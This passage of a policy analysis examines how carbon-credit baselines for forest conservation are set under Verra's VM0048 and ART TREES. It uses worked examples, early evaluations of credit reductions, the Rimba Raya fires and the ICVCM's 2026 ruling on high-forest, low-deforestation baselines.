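To get its share, a developer uploads a digital file of the project's boundary, and Verra adds up the expected loss in the pixels inside it. Suppose a state is expected to lose 10,000 hectares of forest a year and a project there covers 50,000 hectares. Of the project's forest, 10,000 hectares lie near the edge and have an expected loss of 1.2% a year, or 120 hectares. The other 40,000 hectares lie deeper in the forest and have an expected loss of 0.075% a year, or 30 hectares. The project is therefore allocated 150 of the state's 10,000 hectares a year.

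If r is the expected annual loss in a pixel and T is the jurisdiction's total, then:

sum of r over all pixels = T

project's allocation = sum of r over the pixels inside its boundary

If projects do not overlap, their allocations cannot add up to more than T. The allocations add up to T only if the projects cover all the forest where any loss is expected.

Under the older rules, each developer made its own forecast with no shared total, and the methodologies did not require anyone to reconcile the results. If 30 developers in the example state had each forecast a loss of 500 hectares a year, each baseline could have passed its own audit, but together they would have come to 15,000 hectares, 50% more than the whole state was expected to lose.

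The new limit applies to hectares, so it does not constrain how much carbon developers assign to each one. It also does not bind projects in the same jurisdiction that still use older methodologies. The module adds a separate limit for each project, because the same forest can't be cleared twice. If the deforestation allocated to a project over its lifetime exceeds its forest area, Verra issues no more credits.

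### From hectares to credits

The developer supplies the emission factors. It divides the forest into types and estimates the carbon in each from its own sample plots or published sources. It then subtracts the carbon that would remain after clearing, using the average for farmland and other land uses within about 10 kilometres. If the combined uncertainty exceeds 10%, the developer must apply a discount like the one for past deforestation. But the uncertainty calculation leaves out errors in measuring trees and in the equations that convert those measurements into biomass, so the stated uncertainty tends to be too low.

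Suppose that the developer of the project with an allocation of 150 hectares had claimed 500 under an older methodology. Clearing a hectare releases 500 tonnes, and people still clear 100 hectares a year despite the project. Ignoring leakage, the annual credits are:

older baseline: (500 − 100) × 500 = 200,000

new baseline: (150 − 100) × 500 = 25,000

The baseline falls by 70% and the credits by 87.5%. In the example, all the carbon is released at once, but the module spreads the release from roots and dead wood over ten years, and from soil and wood products over twenty.

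Small changes in any of the three inputs still matter. Allocating ten more hectares, a thousandth of the state's total, would add 5,000 credits, or 20%. Using an emission factor of 600 tonnes instead of 500, or counting 90 cleared hectares instead of 100, would add the same amount. The developer no longer controls the allocation but still supplies the emission factor and the count.

The developer has much less room to exaggerate these two inputs than it had with the old forecast. To get back to 200,000 credits by inflating the emission factor alone, it would have to claim 4,000 tonnes per hectare, more than four times the carbon stock reported for Mai Ndombe. Even if it reported no clearing at all, it would receive only 75,000 credits. An outsider can also check both numbers by measuring the trees or examining satellite images.

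The module requires the developer to estimate actual clearing from sample plots, much as the mappers estimate past clearing, and to adjust the result up for uncertainty instead of down. The developer must also look for damage short of deforestation. If someone has built a new road at least 2 metres wide and 50 metres long, the forest within 500 metres on either side stops earning credits until the developer remeasures its carbon.

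Verra and the developer share the work of estimating leakage. Verra draws a belt of forest 2 to 10 kilometres wide around the project and allocates expected deforestation to it in the same way. The developer monitors the belt, and emissions above the belt's baseline count against the project. To account for people who would have moved to the area but clear forest elsewhere in the country instead, the developer surveys local households to find the proportion of recent migrants, and Verra supplies the emission factor. Verra's *Corrections and Clarifications to VMD0055* (2026) reversed a subtraction in the formula for leakage in the belt, because the formula had given a negative result whenever leakage occurred.

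### Who controls each input

| Input | Who produces it | Who checks it | What the developer can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction's boundary | Verra | Verra | May propose a boundary |
| Past forest loss | Contracted mappers | Verra and an outside reviewer | May submit plot data and imagery |
| Forest-cover map | Contracted mappers | Verra and an outside reviewer | May replace its own part with a more accurate map |
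| Risk map | Contracted mappers | Verra and an outside reviewer | May suggest variables and models, and comment on the draft |
| Project's allocation | Verra | Verifier checks how the developer uses it | Chooses the site and draws its boundary |
| Emission factors | Developer | Verifier | Measures carbon or selects published values |
| Actual forest loss | Developer | Verifier | Designs the sample and interprets the images |
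| Leakage | Verra and the developer | Verifier | Monitors the belt and surveys households |

The mappers must reply to every submission but can decline most of them. They should use official government data if it is at least as suitable as the alternatives, so a government can have more influence on the total than any developer.

The mappers are independent of the developers but not of Verra, which selects and pays them and describes them in the module as its agents. Verra also contracts the outside reviewers. Clark Labs worked with Verra on the algorithm and helped to write the test for risk maps. Verra then hired it to map risk in the first 12 jurisdictions, so Clark Labs' maps had to pass a test it had helped to write. Verra held no public consultation on the final algorithm, according to Verra (2024), although it had consulted on an earlier draft tool in 2021. Clark Labs' software, *UDef-ARP*,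 is public, so outsiders with the same input data can repeat the calculations.

Where to site a project may be the most valuable choice developers still have. Verra publishes free maps with one-hectare pixels so that developers can judge whether a project is feasible before committing to it. The maps also show where an allocation would be high.

### Draft maps, final maps and the transition

Outside reviewers check the work twice, first after the mappers have measured past loss and built the forest-cover map, and again after they have built the risk map. Before the second review is complete, Verra releases a provisional risk map and gives anyone three weeks to report errors. Developers can use the provisional map for planning, but a baseline requires an allocation from the final map, which has pixels of 25 to 30 metres and for which Verra charges a fee.

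Verra aims to publish the final data two to three months after the provisional map, but the first ones took longer. Provisional maps for the Brazilian states of Pará, Mato Grosso and Rondônia appeared in December 2024. The final maps for Pará and Mato Grosso followed in June 2025, as Carbon Pulse reported in *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions* (2025), and those for Rondônia in January 2026.

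An allocation is normally valid for six years. Pará's first validity period ran from 2019 to 2024, so it had ended before the final map was available. Verra allows developers to use published data for up to two years after the period ends, or until new data are available. A project in Pará may therefore compare clearing in 2026 with the map's total, which is the average for 2009 to 2018. Verra has listed the next period as 2025 to 2029, which is five years instead of six.

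A project that joins partway through a validity period can choose when to adopt the next baseline. In Verra's example, the jurisdiction's period starts in 2020 and the project in 2024. The developer can move to the next baseline when the new period begins in 2026, or keep the existing one until as late as 2028. Suppose the example state's expected loss falls from 10,000 to 6,000 hectares a year in 2026 and the pattern of risk stays the same. The project's allocation then falls from 150 to 90 hectares, and because 100 hectares are still being cleared, it earns no credits. Keeping the old baseline for two more years would give the developer another 50,000 credits. Verra restricts this option if data for the next period are already available, but late joiners still have some choice of baseline.

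Existing projects must switch to VM0048 at their first verification after the final map for their region has been available for six months. New projects must use it if they apply for listing after those six months. A developer that completes a verification within the six months can obtain one more batch of credits under its old methodology. When a project switches, the developer can apply the new method to future monitoring periods only, which leaves credits already issued unchanged. In June 2025 Verra exempted projects that harvest timber until it had written suitable rules for them.

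The transition therefore depends on how quickly Verra produces maps. By 1 May 2026 it had final data for nine jurisdictions: five Brazilian states, Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and Mai Ndombe province. In April, Calyx Global reported that Verra was close to issuing the first credits under VM0048. Projects in areas without a final map can continue under the older methodologies until their baseline or crediting period is due for renewal. Zimbabwe, the site of the Kariba project, is in the last group on Verra's timetable, and Verra has not yet decided the order of work within that group.

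## Did the new forest baselines reduce credits, and what errors remain?

Early comparisons suggest that VM0048 will substantially reduce credits, though by very different amounts from project to project. In April 2026 Calyx Global compared 15 established Brazilian projects with Verra's new risk maps and estimated that they could earn about 40% fewer credits on average than under their old baselines. Almost half could lose 50% or more, some at least 90%, and a few could gain modestly.

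Calyx Global published these projections before Verra had issued any credits under the method, and there appears to be no public report of a first issuance as of early December 2026.

Brady, Brady and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A first look at VM0048*, written for BeZero, another firm that rates carbon credits. Based on Verra's provisional maps for Amazonas, Mato Grosso, Pará and Rondônia, they expected "substantial reductions" in credits, which would bring many baselines closer to BeZero's own estimates. Verra adjusted the data for all four states before finalising them, so the eventual cuts may differ.

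Both firms sell ratings, so they benefit if buyers believe that credits vary in quality and need outside assessment. Brady and colleagues do conclude that project-level assessment "remains crucial". But this interest would not obviously lead either firm to exaggerate the cuts.

A bigger problem is that agreement with the firms' own baselines may not show that Verra's are accurate. Calyx Global reports that Verra's maps align closely with its independent assessments, but in 2024 it described its model as working in much the same way as VM0048. Both use variables such as distance to roads and rivers, so they could have the same errors. BeZero's dynamic baselines are a better check because they track deforestation on comparable land during the project instead of forecasting it.

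The best test so far is *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, Pankhurst's 2025 master's thesis at Bangor University. It applied VM0048 retrospectively to projects in Colombia that researchers had already evaluated against comparison land. The new baselines were on average 80% more conservative than the old ones (range 59 to 94%), and the avoided deforestation they implied was close to what the evaluations had found. One of the thesis supervisors, Julia Jones, also co-wrote the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, so the test is not fully independent of the earlier criticism of REDD+.

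An 80% lower baseline means at least 80% fewer credits, a much larger cut than the 40% projected for Brazil. The two samples cover different countries and projects, and neither source explains the difference.

Projects may still be over-credited after a 40% cut. Swinfield and colleagues found that the typical first-generation project had achieved about a quarter of the avoided deforestation it claimed. A project that deserved 25 credits but received 100 would still receive 60 after a 40% cut. The Brazilian projects may have been less over-credited than that to begin with, but Calyx Global's average doesn't show whether they were.

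The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative (CCQI 2024) was much more pessimistic. It gave VM0048 the lowest score on its five-point scale, which means that over-crediting is likely and is likely to exceed 30%. It called its findings preliminary because no project had yet used the method. Oeko-Institut, which carried out the assessment, withdrew from the ICVCM's expert panel two months later. The Colombian results are evidence against such a low score, but they test only the hectares of avoided deforestation, not the carbon that developers assign to each hectare.

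### Verifying before the new maps apply

A developer can postpone the switch to VM0048 by one verification if it starts that verification within six months of the final map's release. Verra requires the developer to show a contract with an auditor and a complete draft monitoring report. The developer then normally has a year from its opening meeting with the auditor to finish. If the old baseline has expired, the developer can recalculate it under the old methodology for that verification only.

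Several developers did start early. In April 2026 Calyx Global counted the existing projects due to switch and the verifications already pending:

| Region | Projects due to switch | Due | Verifications pending | Of these, using the new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pará and Mato Grosso | 6 | Already due | 1 | Not reported |
| Peru | 13 | By June 2026 | 5 | 3 |
| Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia | 10 | July 2026 | 4 | Probably none |

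So about six of the nine pending verifications in Peru and the last three Amazon states would avoid the new maps. Calyx Global writes that some projects "were unable, or declined, to wait", so some developers may have needed the income rather than wanted to escape a lower baseline. The effect on credits is the same either way. The example project from the previous section earned 200,000 credits a year under its old baseline and 25,000 under the new one. If its monitoring report covered two years, verifying in time would earn it an extra 350,000 credits.

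The timing rules could also distort the first results. Developers may adopt VM0048 as soon as a final map is available, and those whose baselines rise or barely change have the least reason to delay. If they switch first, the first issuances will show a smaller cut in credits than the eventual average. Verra also allows, but does not require, developers to recalculate credits from earlier years under the new method where the map covers those years.

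VM0048 does not apply to projects registered outside Verra. Cercarbono, a Colombian crediting programme, has its own REDD+ methodology and more than 40 listed projects, mostly in Colombia and Brazil. Verra's shared total for a jurisdiction does not limit these projects' baselines.

### Delays and revised maps

Verra had expected to finalise the first maps in early 2025. By late May it had finalised none of the 13 it originally planned, according to Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines*. It finalised the maps for Pará and Mato Grosso in June and released Peru's on 24 November (Verra, 2025). It promised several more by the end of March 2026, but didn't release those for Colombia, Cambodia and Mai Ndombe until about the start of May.

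Many of the delays had technical causes. Verra found inconsistencies in the forest-cover maps for Cambodia and Colombia. Verra's *Status of VMD0055-Compliant Jurisdictional Maps of Allocated Deforestation Risk* reports that Guatemala's forest-cover maps and reference data both needed work. Most of the forest in Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia is dry and sparse, which makes it hard to map from satellite images. Each delay prolongs the use of the old baselines.

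The Brazilian revisions are harder to judge. Fastmarkets reports that developers had complained that the baselines in the draft maps were too conservative, particularly in indigenous and protected areas. In May 2025 Verra announced it had adjusted the data for Pará and Mato Grosso "to more appropriately address indigenous and protected areas", and was doing the same for Amazonas and Rondônia.

The developers may have been right. A map based on ten years of data could understate the danger to a reserve that people have only recently begun to invade, because the data would contain little clearing there. The revised maps also had to pass outside review.

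But complaints, like the maps that developers may submit, will tend to correct only the baselines that are too low. The jurisdiction's fixed total for expected deforestation does not prevent this bias. If Verra raises the expected clearing in a protected area, it has to lower it somewhere else, but that may be a forest with no project, where nobody loses credits. Projects can therefore receive more credits in total.

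We cannot tell whether the revisions corrected errors or yielded to pressure without knowing which version better predicted clearing in the affected areas. When Verra announced the final maps for Pará and Mato Grosso, it wrote that it had taken feedback into account "where appropriate", but it gave no such comparison and did not quantify the changes. The revisions evidently did not restore the old baselines, since Calyx Global projected large cuts in Brazil after Verra had finalised the maps. Still, developers can influence the maps by complaining, and the published evidence does not show how much they gained.

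### What can still inflate credits

VM0048's ten-year average baselines are too high wherever deforestation is falling for reasons unrelated to the projects. For Amazonas, the 2023 to 2028 baseline uses deforestation from 2013 to 2022, according to Verra's *Allocated Deforestation Risk Maps* (2025). Calyx Global notes that deforestation has been declining in parts of the Amazon. It thinks Verra should, over time, revisit its working assumption that few jurisdictions show a meaningful decline.

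Suppose the example state lost 12,000 hectares a year in the first half of the reference period and 8,000 in the second, and continues to lose 8,000. The ten-year average is 10,000, which is 25% too high. The example project therefore receives an allocation of 150 hectares a year when it should receive 120. If people clear 100 hectares, the developer gets credit for saving 50 hectares instead of 20, so a 25% error in the baseline increases the credits by 150%.

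The six-year validity period limits how long such an error can last, but only if the next maps arrive on time. The first validity period for Pará and Mato Grosso ended in 2024, and in *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*, Verra did not expect even provisional maps for the next period until the last quarter of 2026.

A second source of error is that the maps can overlook legal protection. Calyx Global objects that they are often based only on land cover, and not on how people use the land or who controls it. A well-protected state reserve, or a private forest whose owner has held it securely for a long time, may be in little danger even at the edge of a deforestation frontier. If the map assigns such a forest the average risk for its location, a project there can earn credits for protection that already existed.

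This and the developers' complaint about protected areas can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because some reserves have guards and others are protected only on paper. A map that gives them all the same risk will overstate the threat to guarded reserves and understate the threat to the others. As with the model errors that divided the ICVCM's experts, developers may know which reserves are guarded and which are not.

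Developers also still choose the emission factors. If a factor is 20% too high, the project receives 20% more credits, because the same factor multiplies both the expected and the actual clearing. This error stays at 20% however small the real reduction is, whereas a baseline error grows in percentage terms as the reduction shrinks. But it compounds other errors. Suppose the developer in the falling-deforestation example also assumes 600 tonnes per hectare when the true figure is 500. It then receives 30,000 credits a year when the real reduction justifies only 10,000.

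CCQI also found that the version of the rules it reviewed did not make clear when a developer could leave out a carbon store or a source of emissions. Leaving out some of these, such as dead wood, would tend to reduce the number of credits, while leaving out the fuel burned by vehicles and machinery could increase or reduce it.

Monitoring may now matter more than any of these, because a lower baseline makes the developer's own count of cleared forest more important. The median loss rates that Swinfield and colleagues compared, 0.17% a year in developers' reports and 0.26% in an independent dataset, correspond to 85 and 130 hectares a year in a project with 50,000 hectares of forest. The effect on credits depends on the baseline:

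| Baseline (hectares a year) | Credited hectares if 85 were cleared | Credited hectares if 130 were cleared | Gain from the lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (old) | 415 | 370 | 12% |
| 150 (new) | 65 | 20 | 225% |

The same 45 hectares can more than triple the credits under a realistic baseline, though they made little difference under an inflated one. Verra no longer lets developers set the baseline, but this change has made credits more sensitive to a number developers still report.

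It is less clear that developers have been undercounting. The gap between the two datasets was statistically significant at first, but not after Swinfield and colleagues included degraded forest in the starting area and counted only losses that lasted more than two and a half years. Much of the gap may therefore reflect different definitions of forest. These reports also came from projects under the old methodologies, and VM0048 has stricter sampling rules. Calyx Global plans to compare the first VM0048 monitoring reports with independent satellite data, and to compare emission factors across projects in the same ecosystem.

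### Baselines that are too low

Some projects may now receive fewer credits than they deserve. Calyx Global expected that a project deep inside a forest, with little or no access, would have almost no baseline emissions. That is correct unless someone is going to clear the forest, for example because a new road is about to reach it. A developer that stops the clearing will then earn almost no credits for it. Pankhurst argues more generally that a baseline set in advance cannot account for deforestation that past trends gave no sign of. Such a baseline can be systematically too low as well as too high.

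Even an accurate baseline can make a project financially unviable, and Brady and colleagues warn that this may happen to some projects unless prices rise. They report that each step up BeZero's rating scale goes with a 40% higher price on average, although BeZero has an obvious interest in that claim. A project that loses 40% of its credits needs a 67% higher price to earn the same revenue. Moving up one rating step would not raise the price enough, but moving up two would if the premiums compound. A project that loses 90% of its credits would need ten times the price.

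Some of these projects could fail without harming the climate. Calyx Global estimated in 2024 that at least a third of REDD+ projects were not reducing deforestation, and that high baselines had hidden this. But a project that does protect its forest can also fail if its costs are high and buyers will not pay more per credit to make up for the smaller number of credits.

### The fires at Rimba Raya

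Credits can also lose their value after Verra has issued them. Rimba Raya, an offset project in the peat forests of Indonesian Borneo, has generated more than 33.6 million credits. Fires entered the project in mid-August 2026 and had burned a little over 25% of its area by late November. *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned* (Badgley, 2026) uses NASA satellite data to measure the damage for CarbonPlan, a non-profit that studies offset projects.

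The project aimed to keep out palm oil plantations, a type of planned clearing that VM0048 does not yet cover. But fire can release the carbon stored in any forest project, however accurate its baseline. If a developer correctly receives 100 credits for preventing the release of 100 tonnes, and a fire later releases 20 of those tonnes, 20 of the credits no longer represent avoided emissions.

Badgley estimated the loss from smaller fires at the site in 2010 and 2011, which had cost 47.1 credits for each hectare burned:

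0.25 × 47,237 hectares × 47.1 ≈ 556,216 credits

This is less than 2% of the credits the project has issued. The figure is rough because it assumes that this year's fires were as severe as the earlier ones. This year's fires broke out during what may become one of the strongest El Niño events on record, and El Niño brings drought to the region.

Verra insures against such losses through a buffer pool. Each forest project contributes some of its credits, which nobody can sell, and Verra cancels credits from the pool when a project loses carbon. Rimba Raya has contributed 3.8 million credits, nearly seven times the estimated loss, but Verra has placed all of them on hold, so they cannot currently cover the fires. Badgley could not establish why, but suggested that the hold may be related to the project's legal troubles. The Indonesian government revoked the project's licence in 2024 (Lang,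 2026, *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned*). It is not yet clear which credits Verra will use instead.

Baselines affect how well the buffer pool insures against fires. If a project's baseline was inflated, some of the credits it contributed to the pool represent no real reduction, and cancelling them does not make up for carbon that has burned. Calyx Global expects VM0048 to improve the quality of the pool in future, but in the meantime the lower baselines could drain it if developers abandon their projects. Under the rules Calyx Global described in 2024, Verra would wait at least five years before putting half of an abandoned project's buffer credits on hold. After another ten years, it would cancel enough credits from the pool to cover everything the project had ever issued.

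## Do state and national baselines remove the conflict of interest?

Some programmes credit governments instead of projects. A country, state or province sells credits for reducing forest emissions across its territory, so no developer has to predict what would have happened to one particular forest. But the government usually calculates its own baseline, reports its own emissions and receives the income, so it has much the same reason as a developer to prefer a high baseline.

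The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), run by a subsidiary of the American non-profit Winrock International, credits governments under a standard called TREES. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF), which the World Bank administers, pays governments for measured reductions. Verra's Jurisdictional and Nested REDD+ framework (JNR) covers government programmes that can contain projects. The approach is spreading, with Indonesia registering 38.6 million hectares of forest in nine provinces under TREES in November 2026, according to Republika's *Indonesia Daftarkan 38,6 Juta Hektare Hutan dalam Program REDD+ ART TREES* (2026).

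### How TREES calculates credits

Under TREES 2.0, ART's 2021 standard, a government's baseline is the average annual emissions from deforestation and forest degradation over the five calendar years before crediting begins. The government recalculates the baseline every five years, and it cannot rise unless the government adds a carbon store or an activity to its accounts (ART's answers to ICAO's *Re-application Form for Emissions Unit Programmes*, 2025).

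ART chose a five-year baseline partly because of a test on 60 countries. Analysts used averages of eight different lengths to predict forest loss in each year from 2011 to 2018, and averages of two to six years came closest. The test supports five years over a longer period, but it doesn't show that a five-year average predicts forest loss well.

A state or province normally deducts 20% for leakage. The deduction shrinks as the programme covers more of the country's forest, and disappears at 90%. The deduction for uncertainty depends on a simulation that draws the figures for forest loss and carbon density at random at least 10,000 times, within their margins of error. If H is half the width of the resulting 90% confidence interval, as a percentage, the formula in Winrock International's *REDD+ Uncertainty Training* is:

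deduction = H × 0.524417 / 1.645006 ≈ 0.32 × H

Suppose a state emitted 12, 9, 11, 8 and 10 million tonnes in the five reference years and emits 8 million in the first crediting year. H is 30%.

| Step | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Baseline (five-year average) | 10.00 |
| Reduction (10 − 8) | 2.00 |
| Leakage deduction (20%) | −0.40 |
| Uncertainty deduction (9.6%) | −0.19 |
| Remaining | 1.41 |
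| Contribution to the buffer pool (15%) | −0.21 |
| Credits for sale | 1.20 |

Contributions to the buffer pool, ART's reserve against later losses, normally range from 5 to 25%.

The factor 0.524417 corresponds to a one-sided confidence level of 70%, so the deduction is less than a third of H. The FCPF deducts even less for the same percentage of uncertainty. It deducts 4% when uncertainty is between 15 and 30%, and never more than 15%. Both programmes' deductions, like VM0048's discount, cover only measurement error, not the possibility that emissions would have changed without the programme.

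### The case for scale

If farmers leave a protected forest and clear another in the same state, the state's accounts include the new clearing. A project can only estimate such leakage. A government's accounts still don't include leakage across national borders, and TREES makes no deduction for it.

A government also has less opportunity to choose favourable land. A developer can look for a forest where the risk map overstates the danger, but TREES requires a government to count all the forest inside its boundary. A state or provincial programme must cover at least 2.5 million hectares, and after 2030 ART will accept only national accounting.

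A third argument, made in the ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+* (2026), is that a government controls, "in principle", the laws, taxes and other factors that affect clearing, so a fall below the historical average results from its own actions. This is plausible for law enforcement but not for the world price of beef or a wet year that suppresses fires.

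Finally, a government can fit all the projects in its jurisdiction into its own accounts, so that they share one total. This is called nesting, and it prevents the projects' baselines from adding up to more than the jurisdiction's. It does not by itself prevent over-crediting. Suppose a state has a baseline of 10 million tonnes and allocates 1 million of it to a project. The project emits 0.4 million tonnes, but the rest of the state emits 9.8 million against an allocation of 9 million. The project appears to have earned 600,000 credits, even though the state's total emissions of 10.2 million tonnes are above its baseline. If the project receives its credits, somebody has to cover the shortfall, and if it doesn't, it loses income because of clearing it could not control.

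Under JNR, a government can set projects' shares (see the section on VM0048). A government that also sells credits may prefer to keep those shares low, because it cannot sell a tonne that has been credited to a project. Nesting could therefore correct the developers' bias towards high baselines, but it could also leave a good project with too few credits. Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first jurisdictional and nested REDD+ carbon programme* (2026) reported Verra's first approval of a government-led programme on 2 June 2026, so there is little experience of how this works in practice.

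### What governments can still influence

TREES lets governments choose how to sample the forest and calculate its carbon, provided they explain their methods and follow best practice. Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, found no requirement to prefer the more accurate or more conservative of the available data sources. The lead author is one of the experts who opposed the ICVCM's forest approvals in 2024. Under VM0048, by contrast, the seller does not estimate past forest loss.

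Governments can also reduce the uncertainty deduction by reporting uncertainty incompletely. Winrock International cites a 2024 review in which 91% of countries with REDD+ programmes reported the uncertainty in their activity data, but only 4 to 14% reported it for emission factors and for the equations that convert tree measurements into biomass. TREES requires uncertainty reporting for activity data and emission factors but exempts the equations, on the grounds that their errors are the same before and during crediting. Schneider and colleagues point out that these errors do not cancel, for the same reason that an inflated emission factor inflates a project's credits.

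Governments can also choose when crediting starts. It can begin up to four years before the year in which they apply, so they may already know how much was cleared in those years. Suppose a state normally emits 10 million tonnes a year, but drought and fire raised this to 15 million in both 2020 and 2021. It applies in 2025 and chooses 2022 as its first crediting year, which makes its baseline the 2017 to 2021 average of 12 million tonnes. Emissions have since returned to 10 million, so the state can claim reductions of 2 million tonnes a year for 2022, 2023 and 2024, or 6 million before deductions, without having done anything. If it had to start in 2021, its baseline would be 11 million and it would earn no credits for that year.

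This is a much narrower choice than developers had under the old forest methodologies, but no outsider makes it on the government's behalf.

Such claims would be harder to make if governments had to show that credits paid for new action. JNR calls for evidence that the expected income is decisive for carrying out a government's policies, and the FCPF asks what barriers the programme faces and how it would overcome them. Schneider and colleagues found that the draft of TREES 3.0 let governments list "ongoing" measures and did not require them to show that they had implemented the planned ones.

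ART has since completed TREES 3.0. According to Rainforest Foundation US's *TREES 3.0*, the final version doubles the public comment period for a government's documents to 60 days and requires copies in the other languages the government uses locally. These changes should help outsiders question the figures, but the government still produces them.

### How well do averages predict?

Deforestation often changes from one period to the next by far more than the error in measuring it. Neeff (2021) found that 18 countries that had proposed programmes to the FCPF mostly reported uncertainties of 0 to 20% for the area of forest lost. Oeko-Institut found far larger changes between periods in countries such as Uganda and Cameroon, as described earlier. In a preliminary analysis of tropical moist forest, Schneider and colleagues likewise found that average deforestation over five years was often a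 poor guide to the next five. Successful conservation may explain some of the difference between periods in both cases.

Errors in both directions cancel out across countries only if governments reduce emissions by a lot. In the table below, two states would each emit 10 million tonnes without a programme, but their historical averages are 12 million and 8 million.

| Actual emissions in each state | Credits to the first state | Credits to the second state | Total credited | Real reduction |
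|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 million | 0 | 2 million | 0 |
| 6 million | 6 million | 2 million | 8 million | 8 million |

If neither state does anything, the first still earns 2 million credits before deductions. The second state's apparent increase does not offset these credits, because it has no earlier credits to cancel. If both make the same large cuts, the total is correct, but the first state receives three times as many credits as the second. The second state may also decline to join, leaving only the first state's error, which favours the seller.

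TREES becomes stricter over time because a baseline cannot rise, and each renewal can lower it by including the results of the government's earlier efforts. But this works only if governments stay, and TREES sets no minimum term except for credits that airlines will use. A government that expects deforestation to increase can leave after five years. ART then cancels the credits the government contributed to the buffer pool, but the other credits remain valid.

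Schneider and colleagues consider these contributions too small. Costa Rica, Ghana and Guyana had proposed 5%, and Vietnam 15%. They cite an FCPF programme in Zambézia, Mozambique, where slash-and-burn farming later reversed all the reductions. A 5% contribution would cover a twentieth of such a loss. ART's rules require a government to make up the remainder, but Schneider and colleagues found no fallback if the government refuses.

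They recommend a deduction, set at a 95% confidence level, based on how much deforestation has fluctuated between five-year periods. This would directly address the largest error, but governments could earn few credits unless they cut emissions sharply.

### Paying countries that have lost little forest

Countries that have kept their forest, such as Guyana, earn almost nothing under a baseline set at the historical average, because they have little past deforestation to reduce. A system that pays only for reductions could reward a neighbour that cleared its land first. The Nature Conservancy warns that this may encourage governments to destroy forest to qualify for finance later. It says high-forest, low-deforestation (HFLD) areas are commonly defined as those with more than 50% forest cover and annual loss below 0.22%.

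TREES addresses the problem by raising the baseline:

HFLD baseline = five-year average emissions + (HFLD score × 0.05% × carbon stored in the forest's trees)

The score combines forest cover with the rate of deforestation and is always below 1. Suppose a country's trees store 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, its score is 0.7 and its average emissions are 5 million tonnes a year. The formula adds 7 million tonnes, raising the baseline to 12 million. If emissions stay at 5 million, the country can claim 7 million credits a year, before deductions, without reducing its emissions.

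The claim is valid only if emissions would otherwise have risen to about 12 million. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, argues that a country with a low deforestation rate has been resisting pressure to clear its forests, so its credits represent real reductions (EDF 2023). ART adds that development and demand for farmland threaten intact forests, and that protecting forest elsewhere may push clearing into them. The ICVCM accepted part of this reasoning. Most of the governments applying to ART had already received other money to protect forests, and emissions might rise if that money ran out.

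Both sides rely on a 2024 study by Teo and colleagues at the National University of Singapore. ART told ICAO that the study found that HFLD deforestation rates rose by an average of 0.058 percentage points from 2002 to 2020, and projected a rise of 0.127 points by 2038. Both increases exceed the 0.05% in the formula. Schneider and colleagues note that deforestation was lower than in the past in 132 of the 310 jurisdictions studied, or 43%.

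These results are compatible because an average can rise while many individual figures fall. They support the size of the addition for HFLD areas as a group, but not giving it to every area that qualifies. A country under no new threat gets the same formula as one with roads advancing into its forest, and can more easily keep its emissions low and earn credits. The FCPF allows an increase only if a government demonstrates that circumstances have changed and that the historical average probably understates future losses, a test that TREES 2.0 did not have.

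ART penalises rising emissions only once they exceed the historical average by 15%. In the example, emissions could rise from 5 to 5.7 million tonnes and the country could still claim 6.3 million credits. The ICVCM thought a persistent increase just below the threshold was unlikely, and it had too little evidence to choose a better threshold.

The formula also increases the reward for overstating carbon. If the country in the example reported 24 billion tonnes of stored carbon instead of 20 billion, it would gain another 1.4 million credits a year. The ICVCM cited a 2025 UN technical report on Guyana, the only country to which ART had issued HFLD credits by early 2025, as evidence that the existing checks probably could not prevent overestimation. The ICVCM did not quantify any excess. ART cites two studies that found a greater threat to Guyana's forests than the country's historical baseline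 implied. Guyana might therefore have a sound case for a higher baseline and still have overstated its carbon.

### The ICVCM's decision

The ICVCM had approved TREES credits based on ordinary historical averages in 2024. On 30 April 2026 its board decided that the HFLD version did not yet qualify for the label. The ICVCM's *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026) lists what ART must change:

- Governments must summarise their measures and explain how these address the main causes of forest loss.
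- They must supply evidence, specific to their own territory, that past activities significantly reduced emissions or that the historical average significantly understates future ones. Verifiers must confirm a significant threat of rising emissions at the start and at every renewal.
- Verifiers must compare the carbon stock with other credible sources, check that the sampling was accurate or conservative, and publish the results.
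- ART must end the automatic 10-percentage-point cut in HFLD countries' buffer contributions and show that the remaining contribution is adequate.

Governments must also monitor and compensate for losses for 20 years from the start of crediting.

The change to the buffer pool removed a contradiction. ART had justified smaller contributions on the grounds that HFLD emissions had historically been stable, but it justified the higher baseline on the grounds that this stability was expected to end soon.

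ESG News' *ICVCM Approves GCC Standard And Sets Tougher Conditions For Carbon Credit Integrity* reports that the decision left 58.4 million issued credits ineligible for the label. ART must resubmit a revised version, and the board must vote again before any HFLD credits can carry the label. ART's executive director, Mary Grady, sits on the ICVCM's board but left the meeting before the discussion, according to the ICVCM's *Governing Board Meeting Report* (2026). The ICVCM also recorded dissenting views on the required changes but did not say whether the dissenters thought the changes too strict or too lenient.

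The new carbon check gives someone other than the government a defined role in testing the government's numbers. The test of future threat is harder to apply, because a verifier must decide whether emissions would probably rise by an amount comparable to what the formula adds. This requires judging a deforestation forecast, which verifiers did badly under the old project methodologies, and the government still assembles the evidence.

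An outside model could provide a second estimate of deforestation. *Rethinking HFLD baselines*, by the carbon credit rating firm Sylvera, describes a model that the firm developed with Singapore's climate secretariat to predict deforestation in areas with high forest cover and low deforestation (HFLD). The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) thought such models might count as evidence, though the models have errors of their own and may miss extreme events.

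Several groups also objected to the buyers, telling the ICVCM that oil companies with new exploration concessions in HFLD jurisdictions had bought credits from those same jurisdictions. The ICVCM's account refers to a deal between Guyana and the oil company Hess. The ICVCM replied that its rules cover how programmes generate credits, not who buys them.

### Airlines as buyers

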